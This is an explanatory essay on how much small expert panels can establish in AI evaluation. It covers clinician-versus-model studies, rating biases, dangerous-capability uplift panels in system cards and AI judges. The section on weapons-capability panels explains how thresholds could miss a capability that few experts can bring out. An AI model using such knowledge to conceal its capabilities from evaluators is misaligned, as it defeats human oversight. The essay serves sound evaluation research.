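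The models and clinicians also received different instructions. Mwaniki and colleagues told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, answer as well as they could, make the advice suitable for a community nurse and use local guidelines where appropriate. The clinicians, who did not see the rubric, received a general outline covering a case summary, urgent care, investigations and further advice, and answered as if guiding a nurse. Guidelines and local context, both scoring criteria, appear in the models' instructions but not in the description of the clinicians' outline.

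Mwaniki and colleagues accept that answer length may have contributed to the scores for completeness and omissions, but argue that the longer answers did not contain much more irrelevant material, since clinicians and models scored almost the same on that criterion. This is a fair response to the claim that the models padded their answers, but it does not show that the clinicians did not know what they left out. A doctor advising a trained nurse may omit a routine step because the nurse already knows it.

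The article likewise states that the two tasks were not meant to be equivalent, and that lower clinician scores may reflect sensible decisions under limited resources. It acknowledges that long answers might take nurses more time to read, but argues that nurses would consult a model mainly about difficult cases, where the detail could help them learn. These qualifications fit poorly with its conclusion that the models' answers were "more accurate, safer and more structured than clinicians".

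Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote the longest answers, but o3 generally scored highest. DeepSeek-R1's answers were little more than a third as long as Gemini's, and it still far outscored the clinicians on omissions. But no model's answers were typically close to 100 words, so the Kenyan data cannot show how a model would score at the clinicians' length. Mwaniki and colleagues concede that an answer's length and style may also have shown physicians whether an AI or a clinician wrote it. A physician who recognized an AI answer could have scored it differently on every criterion.

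The Rwandan study has the same weakness. Rutunda and colleagues report that evaluators seemed to prefer the models' structured, comprehensive answers to the clinicians' shorter ones. They suggest that brevity raised the general practitioners' scores on irrelevant content (average 4.02) and lowered their scores on omissions (average 3.38). Because the results from the two countries agree, the gap is less likely to be due to one unusual panel, but the agreement doesn't rule out length as a cause.

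Other evidence suggests that answer length can have a large effect on scores. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters, nearly the same ratio as between the Kenyan clinicians' answers and DeepSeek-R1's. Both models' scores rose as their answers grew, although the instruction changed the content as well as the length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a doubling of length was associated with a 0.59 increase in rubric score on one set of medical questions, even among answers to the same question. The judges in that study were AI models, so the figure cannot be used to correct physicians' scores.

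A word limit can reduce the problem. For *CQA-Eval* (2025), in which physicians rated answers to 100 patients' questions, the researchers told GPT-4 and Llama to stay within 270 words, the length of the longest physician answer. Both models still wrote more on average than the physicians did, because the limit was based on the longest answer rather than a typical one. A stricter test of the Kenyan result would have the models write about 100 words, and give another group of clinicians the models' instructions and enough time to write at length. If the clinicians still scored much lower on knowledge and harm in both comparisons, neither length nor instructions could easily explain the gap.

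## Which errors does an interval leave out?

A 95% interval accounts only for the random errors in its statistical model. *Random error*, such as a rater's lapse of attention or an unusually easy question, can raise or lower scores, and its effect shrinks as the data grow. *Systematic error* pushes results in one direction. For example, if long answers impressed all six Kenyan physicians, the models' scores were too high throughout, and rating more vignettes would not have corrected them.

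### A shared bias of 0.2 points

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but something makes every rater score A 0.2 points too high. The A-minus-B differences vary between items with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the evaluator reports the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (SE). The coverage is then

Φ(1.96 − 0.2/SE) − Φ(−1.96 − 0.2/SE)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

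| Items | Standard error | Typical interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | −0.19 to 0.59 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 2% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0% |

With 25 items, the interval is usually wide enough to include the true difference of zero. With 400 it almost never does.

An evaluator who believes that the bias is no larger than 0.2 points in either direction can extend the interval by 0.2 at each end. For 400 items, that gives −0.10 to 0.50. A Bayesian can instead give the bias a prior centred on zero, with standard deviation τ, which makes the total standard error √(SE² + τ²). If τ is 0.1, the interval for 400 items runs from −0.02 to 0.42, and even with unlimited items it would still extend 0.20 either side of the estimate. The ratings contain no information about a bias that all raters share, so the evaluator has to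 get the bound or the prior from somewhere else.

### When raters can tell who wrote the answer

*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, the diabetes-counselling study from April 2026, compared answers from six senior UK specialists and a system built on GPT-5.1 to the same 144 patient questions about glucose-sensor readings. Three of the specialists scored each response without being told its source, and none scored their own. The AI's responses averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians' 3.58, an estimated difference of 0.782 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.692 to 0.872.

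The analysis had no rater slope, but ordinary disagreement among the specialists is unlikely to explain a gap this large. By the formula used earlier for the rheumatology and counselling studies, the interval would reach zero only if the specialists' individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 1 point or more.

Failed blinding is a more serious concern. The specialists identified the source correctly in 697 of 864 ratings (80.7%), were wrong in 100 and were unsure in 67. Five of the six were right in at least 82% of their definite guesses, and the sixth was right in half. Length was an obvious clue, since the AI's responses averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73.

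The agreement statistics don't rule out a shared bias. For overall quality, the single-rater ICC was 0.272 across all responses, but only 0.154 among the AI's and 0.045 among the clinicians'. The specialists therefore agreed mainly that the AI's responses were better as a group. They could have agreed on this because the responses really were better or because they all liked a style they recognised.

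A rough bound is possible. Suppose that believing a response came from AI, rather than from a clinician, raises its score by g points, with "not sure" halfway between. Correct guesses widen the gap and wrong ones narrow it, so the bias in the gap is

g × (697 − 100)/864 = 0.69g

To produce the whole difference of 0.782, g would have to be 1.13 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

The bias could also have worked against the AI. In *Human or machine?*, Cao and Zhou (2026) gave 60 master's students in translation two texts with either true or false labels. Translations labelled as AI averaged 12.35 out of 15 and those labelled as human averaged 13.67, a mean difference of 0.44 points on each of the three five-point scales. If the diabetes specialists had marked down suspected AI responses by that much, the gap without that bias would be about 1.09. Trainee translators are a weak guide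 to how senior doctors would behave, but the calculation shows how to use an outside estimate of bias.

Blinding can hide which answers AI wrote. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) removed signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, from GPT-4's answers to letters in a newspaper advice column. Forty-three licensed mental health clinicians then guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. They still rated answers higher for scientific quality when they attributed them to an expert (3.75) than when they attributed them to AI (2.93). This 0.82-point difference may not all be bias, because clinicians may have attributed an answer to an expert because it was good.

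Asking raters to guess therefore shows whether blinding failed, but not how much that affected the scores. For the diabetes study, it would be useful to check the gap in the scores given by the specialist whose guesses were no better than chance. One person's scores would be imprecise, but a gap near 0.8 would make recognition a less likely explanation.

### Expectations about a product

Raters who compare two AI models may have opinions about the companies or product names. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studied such expectations in 162 lay users. Each user read a page about one of six GPT or Claude models, then used that model for three tasks. The page described the model accurately, oversold it as a more capable one or undersold it as a less capable one. Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence and competence at 5.46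 out of 7, and the undersold group rated them at 4.79. The gap narrowed after the users tried the models, but it did not close.

The quality of the users' finished work, as scored by GPT-5, rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's true capability. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the description had no effect on quality, but the evidence for this is weaker. Each step up in the description raised quality by an estimated 0.14 standard deviations, and the p-value of 0.276 implies a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.39.

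The users gave impressions of a tool, while an expert panel scores particular answers, so the study can't show how large the bias would be in a panel. Most other experiments with labels also studied the general public. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), the same AI-written advice scored 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality with an "Expert" label than with no label. Familiarity with AI may not reduce the bias much, since labels affected the ratings of participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), who used AI often. Labels also affected the translation students, who are closer to experts.

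The simplest protection against this bias is to hide the models' names. To measure the bias instead, an evaluator can show the names but swap them on a random half of the items. If the names add λ points to A's lead over B, the expected lead is δ + λ on the correctly named items and δ − λ on the others, where δ is the true difference. The average of the two observed leads estimates δ, and half the difference between them estimates λ. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* applied the same principle to medical answers, separately randomising who wrote an answer and who participants believed wrote it.

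Using false labels deceives raters, so the evaluator should explain the deception to them afterwards. To avoid deception, the evaluator can instead ask each rater in advance how good they expect each model to be, then check whether those who expected more of A also rated it further ahead. With six raters, this check will detect only very strong effects.

### Agreement produced by selection

In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people from several professions rated ten AI models' answers to 62 questions. Each person first scored practice answers, discussed them in a group and had to reach at least 80% agreement with experts' ratings. The raters' ICC in the main study was 0.84, far above the values in the dental and diabetes studies.

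High agreement after such a test is weak evidence that people in general would agree. Suppose half of a profession shares the experts' approach and matches their ratings 90% of the time, while the other half takes a different but defensible approach and matches those ratings 60% of the time. If candidates must match at least four of five practice ratings, 92% of the first group and 34% of the second will pass, so the first group will make up 73% of the panel. If the first group prefers model A by 0.3 points and the second prefers B by 0.3, the true average difference across the profession is zero, but the panel will favour A by 0.14 points on average. Its members will also disagree less than the profession does.

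Everyone in this study passed the test, so it apparently excluded nobody. The high ICC is probably due more to the training and the scoring method, which compared every answer with a reference answer, than to selection. Training, like selection, can make raters' opinions more alike.

Screening is still a reasonable way to catch careless raters, and it does the least harm when the practice items have answers that no competent expert would dispute. An evaluator who screens on matters of judgement should report how many people failed and let some of them rate a sample of the real items. If their ratings show a different gap between the models than the ratings of people who passed, the result depends on the screening.

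### Recruitment from one place

The diabetes specialists worked at major teaching hospitals, including several in London, and the researchers recruited them partly through professional referral. Several were also co-authors. The developers had refined the AI's instructions using feedback on its tone and clarity from a senior diabetologist at one of the hospitals. If colleagues share a taste in how to talk to patients, the AI's style may have suited this panel better than it would suit doctors elsewhere.

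Treating the raters as random does not solve this, because a preference that all panel members share does not show up in the spread within the panel. In the earlier example, experts' gaps between A and B had a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Suppose this combines a standard deviation of 0.2 points between hospitals and 0.15 points between colleagues at the same hospital. The table ignores uncertainty from the items.

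| Panel of eight | True standard error | Typical estimate from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| All from one hospital | 0.207 | 0.053 |
| Two from each of four hospitals | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| One from each of eight hospitals | 0.088 | 0.088 |

For the panel from one hospital, a 95% t interval would contain the true difference only about 44% of the time. Adding more colleagues from the same hospital would lower the coverage further.

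Professional background can also matter. In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, two experts scored simplified medical reports from 4 to 20. A sports scientist scored AI-written versions 1.1 points higher than human-written ones, while a geriatrician scored them 0.6 points lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. One expert per field is too few to show that the fields differ, but a panel from only one field would have given no sign that they might.

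Volunteering also affects who joins a panel. Aledhari and colleagues recruited raters through professional networks, and each rater worked about 60 hours without pay. More than three-quarters of them used AI every day at work. People willing to volunteer that much time may be unusually interested in AI.

The best remedy is to recruit from several unconnected institutions and record how many people declined. The evaluator can then recalculate the difference leaving out one institution at a time. If the first panel has to come from a single institution, adding even a small second panel from elsewhere would be more informative than enlarging the first.

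### One stored answer per question

The diabetes system answered each question once, and all three raters scored the same text. Another run might have produced a better or worse answer. Adding raters would make the score for that text more precise but would provide no information about other runs.

Whether an interval includes this variation depends on the claim. If the questions stand for a larger set, differences between runs add to the spread between questions, and an interval based on that spread includes them. If the questions are fixed, the interval leaves out a variance of

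σ²(run) / (m × I)

for each model, where σ(run) is the standard deviation in quality between runs on the same question, m is the number of answers stored per question and I is the number of questions. If σ(run) is 0.5 points and m is 1, the missing standard error is 0.04 for 144 questions but 0.16 for ten.

Single answers work much less well for finding rare failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of ten runs on some question, one stored answer has a 90% chance of missing it. With ten answers, the chance of missing it is 35%, and it takes 29 answers to bring that chance below 5%.

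The raters in the study by Aledhari and colleagues each collected their own answers from the models' websites, so their scores include differences between runs. But when two raters disagreed, they may have been reading different answers. (Collecting the answers also weakened the blinding, since raters could remember which model had written what.) To separate differences between runs from differences between raters, an evaluator can generate three answers to each question in a sample and have at least two raters score every answer. The sample should include every model, because some are more consistent than others.

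### A reliable rubric for the wrong quality

A high ICC shows that raters are measuring something consistently, but it doesn't establish *validity*, which is whether they are measuring the quality the evaluator wants to know about. For example, raters who counted the words in each answer would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would not measure medical quality.

Aledhari and colleagues measured, on a scale of 1 to 5, how faithfully each answer matched one expert-approved reference answer. GPT-5.2 averaged about 1.8, close to "mostly unfaithful", and seven other models had similarly low scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.0. The paper acknowledges that a correct answer with a different structure or emphasis could score poorly.

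Aledhari and colleagues argue that style does not explain the results. All the reference answers had a similar neutral style, yet the gap between the top two models and the rest ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points across questions. Automated measures of length, wording and meaning also did not predict the human scores. These findings make it less likely that raters simply preferred one format. But raters may have rewarded answers that made the same choices of content as the reference, so the findings don't show that the scores measure correctness. The narrow intervals around these models' averages describe similarity to the reference, and a buyer who reads them as intervals for quality could reject a good model.

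The diabetes rubric has a milder version of the problem. Its overall score gives six qualities equal weight, and the AI's lead was 1.06 points for empathy but 0.56 for clinical accuracy and 0.50 for following guidelines. Averaging only the last two would reduce the lead from 0.78 to 0.53. The safety flags are also too coarse to compare the risks. Raters flagged major concerns in three ratings for each source, but 20 of the 23 written comments on flagged ratings were about the AI's responses. Most of those 20 were about eligibility for a class of diabetes drugs under National Health Service rules.

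An evaluator can test a rubric by adding answers of known quality. Some should be correct but organised differently from the reference, and others should match its style but contain a serious error. If raters prefer the answers with errors, the rubric needs revising before it is used to compare models. Using several different reference answers, as Aledhari and colleagues recommend, would reduce the penalty for a correct but unusual answer. For patient advice, a stronger test is whether higher-scoring answers help patients understand their readings and make safer decisions.

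## What can a handful of experts establish about a dangerous capability?

AI developers also ask experts whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. The answer affects who may use the model and which safeguards it needs. This question is harder for a small panel than comparing two models, because the worst mistake is to miss an ability that only a few experts would notice.

Developers publish their findings in a *system card*, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic relied on experts' judgement partly because the model had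 already reached the top of many objectively scored tests.

### What the April panel could show

More than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, tested Mythos Preview and rated its *uplift*, the amount of help it gave, from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model gave nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it is like consulting one of the world's leading experts. The median was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic gives no interval for these ratings.

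The system card does include a rule for reading them. A median of 2 or more is a meaningful signal that the model has reached the lower threshold. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give a 4, that is a meaningful signal that the model may have reached the higher one. Mythos Preview met the first condition, and Anthropic applied the safeguards that go with the lower threshold. (It withheld the model from general release for a different reason, the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.)

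A panel of this size can establish a median fairly well. Suppose two of 13 experts gave a 3, the rest gave a 2 or less, and the panel resembles a random sample of similar experts. Under a uniform prior, the probability that most such experts would give a 2 or less is more than 99%. The share who would give a 3 or more is much less certain, with a 95% credible interval from 5% to 43%.

The higher threshold depends on the top of the scale, where the panel provides the least information. With 13 experts, a third means at least five. With three experts, the rule requires all three to give a 4. The table shows how often each panel would meet the condition.

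| Share of such experts who would give a 4 | 13 experts: five or more do | 13 experts: at least one does | 3 experts: all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 1% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 10% | 95% | 0.8% |
| One third | 45% | over 99% | 4% |
| 50% | 87% | over 99% | 12.5% |

The rule requires at least three experts to give the model a 4. If half of the profession thought that the model matched a world-leading expert, a panel of three would still fail to meet that minimum seven times out of eight. Only two experts tested Mythos Preview on chemical weapons, so even if both had given it a 4, at least one biologist would have had to agree.

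### The panels in September and November

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that two of three chemistry experts gave the model a 3 and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3, which hides the 0, and the mean is 2, a score none of them gave. The biology experts' median was again 2.

The 0 is hard to interpret. The experts generally used an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards, but it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. The third expert may have run into these refusals, asked about a weaker area or judged the same help more strictly. A low score in this kind of test shows that the model did not help one chemist, but it could still help another, so the 0 is weak evidence against the two 3s.

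Anthropic plots each expert's ratings as dots, which is more informative than a median, but doesn't say in the text how many biology experts took part. It gives 95% intervals for some of the automated tests, which it says count for less than they used to, but none for the expert ratings.

The strongest evidence in the September ratings comes from experts who tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, because a rater's harshness or leniency affects both scores and cancels out when they are compared. The biology experts in this group rated the newer model the same or lower, and two of the chemistry experts rated the two models the same. These ratings support the claim that Mythos 5.1 was not a large advance on Mythos 5. They are weaker evidence on whether either model was near the higher threshold. In June, Anthropic had called that judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

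Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the higher threshold, citing the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. An outside review that month agreed that this was probably right, but objected that the conclusion depended too heavily on a few people, perhaps fewer than ten in all, with only three for chemistry. The review also criticised the fact that no independent group with access to the unpublished evidence had published an assessment of these risks.

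The definition of the higher threshold had also changed since April, although the uplift scale stayed the same. In April, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams to develop new weapons, and Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, many models already did. By September, a model had to be able to replace the human experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to such work. Experts can report how much a model helped them, but the company decides how much help is too much, and a larger panel would not settle that question.

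A separate exercise in September tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the others. The organisers concluded that the other three teams had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

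That conclusion needs more support than a comparison of two teams with three can give. Ten different pairs of teams could take the top two places, in any order. If specialists and generalists were equally good, the two specialist teams would take both places by chance one time in ten, so even the clearest possible result would have been weak evidence of a difference. Finding no difference is even weaker evidence that the two groups are equal.

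*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two similar exercises from the system card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Thirteen of 16 participants in one and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that matching the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The quoted passages contain no intervals, but with a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for 13 of 16 is 57% to 93%.

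That interval covers what similar participants would believe, not whether they are right. People who have just finished a task with a tool cannot easily judge how they would have done without it, so a control group gives better evidence of whether the tool helped. In April, Anthropic had 12 biologists write a technical protocol with Mythos Preview while six others used only the internet, and graders counted the critical errors. The group with the model did significantly better, but its protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and none was complete.

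### When nobody says yes

A unanimous "no" sounds decisive, but the number of people who were asked limits what it can show. Under a uniform prior, n experts who all say no leave a Beta(1, n + 1) posterior for the share θ of similar experts who would say yes. The probability that θ is below some value x is then

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

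One-sided bounds suit this case, because nobody doubts that the share could be close to zero.

| Experts, all saying no | Upper bound on the share who would say yes | Chance that the next expert says yes | Chance that at least one of the next ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 20% | 71% |
| 10 | 24% | 8% | 48% |
| 16 | 16% | 6% | 37% |
| 58 | 5% | 2% | 14% |

None of the three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a 4, so they belong in the first row. Their ratings are compatible with half of all such chemists giving a 4. Lowering the upper bound on that share to 5% would take 58 experts, none of whom gave a 4, and that may be more suitable people than a company could recruit and vet in the weeks before a release.

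A sceptical prior lowers these bounds, especially for the smallest panels. If the evaluator included eight earlier experts who had all said no about similar models, the bound would fall from 53% to 22% for three experts and from 16% to 11% for 16 experts. But the earlier experts judged weaker models, so a prior based on their answers assumes that the new model is much like the old ones, which the panel is supposed to check.

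Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits that Anthropic had set for ruling this out with automated tests, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on staff impressions and the survey. None of the 16 thought that the model could do the job, then or with better tools in the near future.

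If those 16 were a random sample of the staff, up to 16% of their colleagues might have disagreed. Employees know the job better than any outsider, but their employer has an interest in the answer, and a bias they all share would not show up in the count.

In April Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had at the previous release, but did not hold one. It based its conclusion mainly on its daily experience of the model, and on the judgement of the officer responsible for its safety policy.

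In a survey of this size, one changed answer noticeably shifts the upper bound. With one yes out of 18, the bound is 23%. If that person changed to no, it would fall to 15%.

Clarification is reasonable when people may have misunderstood a question, but it has to correct mistaken "no" answers as well as mistaken "yes" answers. Suppose a fifth of a company's staff really believe a model can do the job, and follow-up conversations persuade half of them to withdraw their answer. If the interviewer speaks only to the people who said yes, the published share will be 10%, and the interviewer will never find anyone who said no by mistake. It would be fairer to give the same clarification to everyone, or to all those who said yes and a random sample of those who said no, and to publish the answers from before and after.

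### Why the share is not the probability of harm

An upper bound of 16% applies to the share of experts who would say yes, not to the probability of danger. The model either has the capability or doesn't, regardless of how many experts notice it.

Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% probability that a model has some dangerous capability. Each expert has a fixed chance of finding the capability if it exists, independently of the others, and no expert reports it if it doesn't. The table gives the probability that the capability exists after every expert has failed to find it.

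| Chance that an expert would discover a real capability | After 3 experts | After 10 experts | After 16 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 2% | 19% | 17% | 15% |

Three experts who find nothing are nearly enough to rule out a dangerous capability that is easy to discover, but if finding it takes an unusual specialism or an unusual way of asking, even 16 barely lower the starting 20% probability that the model has it. The number of experts doesn't show how hard the capability is to find. An evaluator can get some idea of the chance of discovery by giving a new panel an older model with a known, well-hidden ability and recording how many people find it.

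This example optimistically assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If the test version refuses certain requests, or if nobody on the panel knows how to use the model's research tools well, all the experts are likely to miss the same thing, and adding more of them will not help much. More time with the model, or a better version of it, could help more than several extra experts.

To cause harm with a capable model, someone would also need the intent to misuse it, access to it, a way round its safeguards and the practical skill to act on its advice. A 0 to 4 uplift rating contains almost no information about the first three. The probability of harm could therefore be low even if the whole panel found the model capable, or too high even if the panel found no uplift.

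### What one dissenting expert can add

Suppose now that experts can also be wrong in the other direction. A real capability has a 10% chance of being noticed by any given expert, and 1% of experts would report a capability that does not exist. Out of 13 experts, one says yes and 12 say no. A yes is ten times as likely if the capability is real (10% against 1%), while a no is only slightly less likely (90% against 99%). Starting again from 20%, which is odds of 0.25, the new odds are

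0.25 × 10 × (0.90/0.99)¹² = 0.80

or a probability of 44%. If all 13 had said no, it would have been 7%. The majority verdict is the same in both cases, and so is the median of the scores, but the single yes makes the capability about six times as probable.

The result depends heavily on how often experts raise false alarms. If 5% of them would, the probability after one yes is only 21%. A dissent is therefore most useful when others can check it. If the dissenting expert can produce the model's answer, and two others with the right background confirm that it is correct and hard to find elsewhere, the false-alarm rate hardly matters. The panel has then demonstrated the capability, regardless of what the other 12 experts experienced.

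Anthropic's requirement that a third of the experts give a 4 protects against false alarms. If each of 13 experts has a 5% chance of giving an undeserved 4, there is a 49% chance that at least one will. Several panel members had found that the model helped most where they knew least, and one of the company's experts warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field, which could lead to an undeserved 4.

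But with the same requirement, a panel would usually miss an ability that one expert in ten can bring out, and someone determined to cause harm might keep trying until they found it too. It is better to have other specialists investigate whenever a single expert gives the top score of 4, and to decide about the threshold only after they have finished. This still protects against mistakes without averaging away the most important observation.

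### What a system card should report about its panel

Readers can do these calculations only if developers publish the numbers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria include reporting measures of uncertainty and the number of times the developer ran each test. When people grade a model's answers, the developer is expected to report who the graders were, how they worked and how much they agreed. The criteria also cover any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

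The first version of the standard covers only *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It leaves out open-ended testing by experts and trials that measure how much a model helps people, the two kinds of evidence that now matter most in Anthropic's decisions on weapons. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that the standard rates how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a poor one could score well if its developer described it fully.

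Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies had used versions of the same virology test. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but it was also the only one that left out human experts' scores. As a result, no report showed readers both how precise a model's score was and how it compared with experts' scores.

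Of the 23 criteria in the summary of the comparison, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included saying concretely which results would have led the company to a different conclusion. These findings are the judgement of a panel of three researchers. Two of them usually assessed each test separately, and then all three met to settle disagreements by consensus or, in a few cases, by majority vote. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies for comment and accept that reasonable people could score some criteria differently.

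The missing criterion matters even more for expert panels than for benchmarks. Anthropic's April rule largely provided one by naming the scores that would count as a signal. In November, Mowshowitz agreed with the company that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. He also doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden advance before it happened. Without a stated number, each new result can look like a small step up from the last, and none has to trigger anything.

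Extending the standard to panels would need few new ideas. A developer could state how many experts it invited, how many took part in each field, how many gave each score, whether anyone rated more than one scenario, and how experts who had tested an earlier model changed their ratings. It could also describe every top score and what happened when others checked it. Facts such as the number of chemists on a panel are safe to publish. For test details that are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body should review them and confirm the developer's account.

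## Can AI judges make up for a shortage of experts?

An evaluator who can't find or afford enough experts can ask an AI model to score the answers instead. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) put the cost of evaluating one answer at $9.17 for a Rwandan doctor and about 12 cents for their most expensive AI judge.

An evaluator can add an AI judge to the panel as an extra rater, whose scores count like an expert's. Alternatively, the judge can score many answers while experts score a random sample of them, and the evaluator uses that sample to correct the judge's average. The extra-rater approach works only if AI judges make roughly the same kinds of error as experts, and make them independently.

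### AI judges as extra raters

AI judges differ far more in severity than trained people do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered hypotheses and had 12 AI judges score 2,377 student essays. On the Portuguese essays, marked out of 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the harshest 189 points below. On the English essays, the range of the judges' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained people who had marked each set differed by about 1%. Correlation with human scores did not reveal these differences in severity, since it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for every judge on the Portuguese essays.

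An AI judge's severity cancels out of a comparison when the same judge scores both models, but the judge can change without much notice. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would be about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. If an evaluator used the judge to score model A before such an update and model B after it, two equally good models would appear to differ. Scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with the old and new versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts.

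Running the same AI judge again adds little. In the Portuguese scores, the variance between repeated runs was 1,877, while the variance from differences between judges on particular essays was 3,471. Averaging three runs cuts the first to 626 but doesn't change the second.

A judge can be consistent and still score the wrong model higher, which is a more serious problem for comparing models. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, 15 counselling experts and four AI judges scored 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. All four judges scored overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points out of 5. The AI counsellor, GPT-4-turbo, had minimal instructions in six sessions and a structured procedure to follow in another six. The table gives the average scores.

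| Rater | Overall quality, minimal | Overall quality, structured | Gain from structure, overall quality | Gain from structure, partnership with the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 | +1.11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 | +2.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 | +1.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 | +1.39 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 | +1.89 |

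The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions. On overall quality, two of the four AI judges preferred the minimal sessions by almost half a point, and the average across all four also favoured the minimal ones. Subtracting each judge's leniency would not correct this, because it leaves the differences between the two kinds of session unchanged. On partnership, however, every judge agreed with the experts about which sessions were better. In their written reasons, the judges often rewarded a respectful tone and quick planning, while the experts criticised shallow reflection of the client's emotions. An evaluator therefore needs to check a judge separately on each quality it will score.

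*Rating the Raters* found a similar pattern in a different task, labelling hateful comments. It used many-facet Rasch models to place nine AI raters on a scale calibrated with human ratings. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. But in 30 of the 90 combinations of rater and question, the rater was significantly stricter or more lenient than its general severity predicted. The AI raters readily applied the overall label "hate speech" but were generally slow to say that a comment called for violence or genocide. They agreed well with each other on the violence question (an alpha of 0.76), although they did not use its five response options in a sensible order.

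In the closest test to a small expert panel, from Rwanda, Williams and colleagues had five AI judges score answers that six doctors had scored for Rutunda and colleagues. Using a Bayesian cumulative logit model, they counted a judge as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected score had at least a 95% probability of being within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, passed on four of the eleven criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. Nearly all the judges gave every answer a perfect score on demographic bias, though the doctors found some problems.

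Length also influenced some of the judges more than the doctors. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.20 for the doctors and for GPT-5, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini. Three of the five judges would therefore have worsened the problem of long answers in the Rwandan and Kenyan studies.

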